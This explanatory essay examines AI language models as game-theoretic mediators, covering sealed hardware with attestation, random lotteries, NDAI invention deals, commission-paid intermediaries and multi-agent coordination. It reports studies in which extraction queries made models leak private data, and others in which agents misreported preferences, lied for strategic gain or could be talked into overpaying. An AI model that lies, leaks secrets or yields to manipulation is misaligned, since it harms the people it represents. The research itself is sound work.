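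Even with restricted output, a person who could ask repeatedly, entering a different number each time, could find the other's exact wealth. If that wealth is a 32-bit number, this would take at most 32 answers. The model doesn't retain earlier questions, so something else has to count them. A mediator in a long relationship also needs a memory. For instance, the firm that mediates between a worker and a series of clients has to track the payoff it has promised the worker, which a model would need a separate record to do.

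Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than cryptography's because they depend on the model's ability and the security of its surroundings rather than on a proof. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of 1,000 small networks gave neighbouring points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time and recognized 14% of the valid colourings, but it did better at writing code to perform the check. Current models are much stronger, but exact calculations should still be done in ordinary code, which anyone can check.

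Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built and tested a system of this kind. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it runs. The proof, called an attestation, is a signed digital fingerprint. Here it covers the model, its inputs and its output, so a user can confirm that the agreed model produced the answer.

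The seal keeps the computer's operator from reading the data, but the model can still reveal secrets in its answers. Duddu and He tested three small models on private documents, sets and databases. When they used queries designed to extract protected details, the unprotected models revealed some in 49–100% of their answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. Average leakage fell to 5% or less in every test.

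The check takes about 9 seconds and a rewrite another 29, while attestation adds less than 0.2% to the running time. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the unprotected models, but one model's score for finding the common elements of private sets fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The owners of the data must also list in advance what counts as sensitive, and everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer. The system hides the length of its answers, but Duddu and He do not guarantee protection against other physical leaks, such as those attackers find by measuring a processor's power use.

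### Separating judgement from the rule

An attestation proves which model and prompt produced a recommendation. But players can't learn from it what the model would recommend in other cases, so they can't check that reporting their information honestly and following the recommendations are in their interest.

A mediator could avoid much of this problem by dividing the work between a language model and published code. In the version of Chicken where Row's car may be armoured, Row could submit inspection papers. The model would read them and output only "ordinary" or "armoured". The code would then draw the advice from the lottery for that output.

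This division also limits what Row can achieve by persuasion. If Row tricks the model into giving the wrong answer, Row gains no more than by lying to a canonical mediator, and the lottery of a communication equilibrium already makes that unprofitable. The model must read each player's report separately, so that Row's papers can't affect the lottery or what the model concludes about Column. The lottery also needs a margin for mistakes the model makes without being tricked. If the model can detect forged papers, it comes closer to a mediator that knows the players' true types, which can achieve more.

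The method works only if someone can list the possible types in advance. A mediator that turns free text directly into advice lacks this protection, because nobody can write an inequality for every possible argument. Duddu and He tested whether queries could extract secrets, but not whether a persuasive report could change the advice.

### Drawing lots

Language models are poor at choosing at random. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) asked six models to choose between two actions with given probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, leading models almost always chose the more likely action. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six chose each action about half the time, but they did so by switching actions in 80–99% of consecutive decisions.

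Either habit would ruin the best lottery for Chicken. A mediator that nearly always picked the most likely outcome would nearly always tell both drivers to swerve, and a driver who knew this would dare. If the mediator alternated, drivers could predict the next outcome from the previous one.

The language of the prompt can also bias a model's random choices. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models' coin tosses were nearly fair in one language and heavily biased in another. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models can imitate a random number generator step by step, but that this takes a lot of computation.

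An external random number generator solves the problem. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, three leading models given one took the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times in 960 decisions, against an expected 166. A mediator can go further and leave the draw entirely to code. If the players don't trust the generator, each can supply a secret number and the code can combine the numbers, as in a jointly controlled lottery.

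AI agents may also need a mediator's random signals because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests over two resources to complete eight jobs. Giving each agent a different random number, instead of one number shared by the whole group, barely changed the total demand for each resource. But it led agents in the same group to choose different resources, and 9 of 24 groups completed every job.

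### Agents that misreport

Players in a communication equilibrium do best by being honest, but AI agents may still misreport. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two models bid in an auction where bidding one's true value is always optimal. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other did so only once, although its bids were close to its true value and the item always went to the right bidder.

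Other agents lie when the rules reward it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested methods that assign participants to places according to their stated preferences. Agents who misreported their preferences often got a better place under a method that rewards strategic lies. Lying could also help in some cases under another method, but the agents who tried it often hurt themselves. A mediator for AI agents therefore needs incentives with a margin of safety, as a mediator for people does, and should keep working even if some agents lie without a good reason.

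### Negotiating in a sealed room

An inventor must describe an idea to sell it, but an investor who has heard the description can use the idea without paying. To solve this old problem, Stephenson and colleagues combine AI agents with a trusted execution environment. They call their solution an NDAI agreement, after the non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

Suppose an invention is worth $1 million to the investor, and the inventor could earn $200,000 from it alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and earns $200,000, while the investor earns nothing. Under an NDAI agreement, each side sends an AI agent into the sealed environment.

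1. The inventor's agent reveals the idea to the investor's agent.
2. The agents bargain over a price. They split the extra $800,000 equally, so the price is $600,000.
3. If both accept, the system releases the idea to the investor and the money to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the system deletes everything.

The inventor gets $600,000 and the investor gains $400,000. Either side may also decline to send an agent, which leaves both where they started.

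Real hardware can fail, so the inventor can split the secret among k environments run by different providers, all of which would have to collude to steal it. If each provider's breach comes to light with probability p and discovery costs the colluders a penalty C, the arrangement protects secrets worth up to

k · C · (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1/2 and a penalty of $1 million, one provider can protect an invention worth up to $1 million, and three can protect one worth up to $21 million. The inventor reveals only part of a more valuable invention. The formula treats the chances of detection as independent, so a flaw common to all the chips could defeat the protection.

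The agents can also make mistakes. Suppose inventions are worth anything from nothing to $1 million, and the correct price is 60% of the value. The investor's agent offers this price plus or minus a random error of up to E. The inventor's agent refuses low offers, so only overpayments go through, and they average E/2. An error-free deal earns the investor $200,000 on average, so using the agent is still profitable as long as E is below $400,000. A cap on the agent's budget raises this limit to $600,000.

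Manipulation is a harder problem than random errors. A cap limits the damage from manipulation but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the cap is $600,000, the highest price a faultless agent would pay. If the inventor's agent could always persuade the investor's agent to pay that much, the investor would lose $100,000 on average.

### Agents that can't recognize safety

An NDAI agreement works only if the agents talk openly inside it. In an early test using the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances, language models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they had NDAI protection. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, suspected that the models couldn't tell when they were safe.

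In one experiment, ten models each acted as an inventor's agent and answered an investor's questions about ten inventions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed.

| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It isn't secure | 0.303 |
| It is secure, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is secure, and the attestation passes | 0.468 |
| It is secure, but the attestation fails | 0.091 |

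All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation. When the attestation passed, seven revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. On average, the claim of security alone raised disclosure about six times as much as the passing attestation did, so a dishonest operator could have obtained much of the effect by falsely claiming security.

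The experiment simulated both the environment and the attestation, and companies have since released newer models. Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of belief, because an agent may withhold information for other reasons. Users can reduce the problem by having ordinary software check the attestation before they share secrets, but their agents must still act on the result.

A user's trust in a system also doesn't show that the system deserves it. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 20 people prepared with an AI mediator for a negotiation, and 18 prepared with a human one. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, without participants needing proof that it was deserved.

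### A mediator paid by commission

A company that runs an AI mediator may earn a share of each sale, as an estate agent does. It then wants prices to be high and deals to close. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary*, asks whether such an intermediary can still help when it can neither commit to a price nor force anyone to accept one.

Suppose a seller values an item at 40 with probability 4/5 and otherwise at 65, while a buyer is equally likely to value it at 60 or 100. If the seller names the price, even a seller who values the item at 40 asks for 100, because a 1/2 chance of a profit of 60 is better than the certain profit of 20 from asking for 60. Buyers who value the item at 60 therefore never get it, and the traders' expected total gain is 27.5 out of a possible 35.5.

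By Yamaguchi's formulas, an intermediary that names the price and takes 5% of it from the seller can raise the total to about 33.6 if the players have the best possible means of communication. The intermediary offers 60 whenever the seller reports the low value. If both traders report high values, it offers 100 about 45% of the time and 60 otherwise. The seller refuses the offers of 60, and those refusals discourage low-value sellers from claiming the high value.

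The intermediary has less reason than the seller to risk a price of 100. Raising the price from 60 to 100 triples the profit of a seller who values the item at 40, but increases the commission by only two thirds.

If the commission exceeds about 23%, the gain disappears. A larger commission reduces what sellers earn by truthfully reporting a low value. To keep them honest, the intermediary would have to offer 100 less often when both traders report high values. Then, when it was supposed to offer 60, the buyer would more often have a high value, so the intermediary would ask for 100 instead. An unbiased intermediary can achieve full efficiency in more cases than one paid by commission.

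Traders can allow for a commission they know about, but a hidden tendency in the model is harder to correct. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), models bargained against themselves, and buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These models were negotiating rather than mediating, but a mediator built on one of them might also favour one side.

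### One shared agent or many

A mediator is worth having only if the agents do worse without one. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, and their contracts captured 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit before counting the cost of delay. The negotiations took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Under the experiment's penalties for delay, the extra rounds cost 21–34% of the possible profit. Liang and Xu treat these penalties as a stress test, and agents that exchange offers in seconds might lose much less.

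In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, while the strongest never did. A simple program could block such contracts. In this setting, a mediator for strong models could mainly save time or change how they divide the profit.

Agents have more trouble when several users compete for a resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one test, the users were researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the shared agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. In the largest teams, many agents never acted.

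The shared agent wasn't always the best solution. In one task, four users' agents had to decide which software changes to merge before a deadline. Telling them the order of priority and which change to drop raised the team's result from about 80% of the best possible value to 97%, compared with 92–93% for the shared agent. In group bookings, agents often paid before reading a message about another user's request. Putting one agent in charge of payment hardly helped. A program that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed bookings with Opus 5 and 62% with Claude Sonnet 5.

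Because the users' requests were fixed, these tests leave out the main difficulty in mediation theory, which is that users may misreport what they need. Real users who know that a shared agent favours urgent jobs have a reason to call every job urgent. *Worse Together* mostly measures the group's total success, not whether each user would choose the shared agent over their own agent. In CoopEval, by contrast, language models could refuse a mediator, and the weaker models often did.

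### People outside the deal

The other requirements protect the mediator's clients, and a cartel would want them too. A sealed system that kept bids secret, gave private advice and could prove it followed the agreed rule would suit competing sellers better than RealPage's software did.

The same technology could let a regulator inspect a mediator. Shumailov and colleagues describe a system that examines a company's code and data and reports to the regulator only whether the company stores personal information unsafely. A similar system could report whether a pricing mediator recommends higher prices than each seller would choose alone. The answer would be only as reliable as the model's judgement, and sellers would have little reason to allow the inspection unless the law required it.

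One of Paliskara and colleagues' tests did include the effect on outsiders in its measure of success. Agents acting for urgent patients had to find places in a clinic's full calendar, and a booking succeeded only if the displaced patient got a new appointment. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the shared agent. AI agents can therefore protect outsiders when their task includes it. The people who set the clinic task wanted displaced patients protected, but competitors who write their own mediator's instructions have no such interest in protecting their customers.
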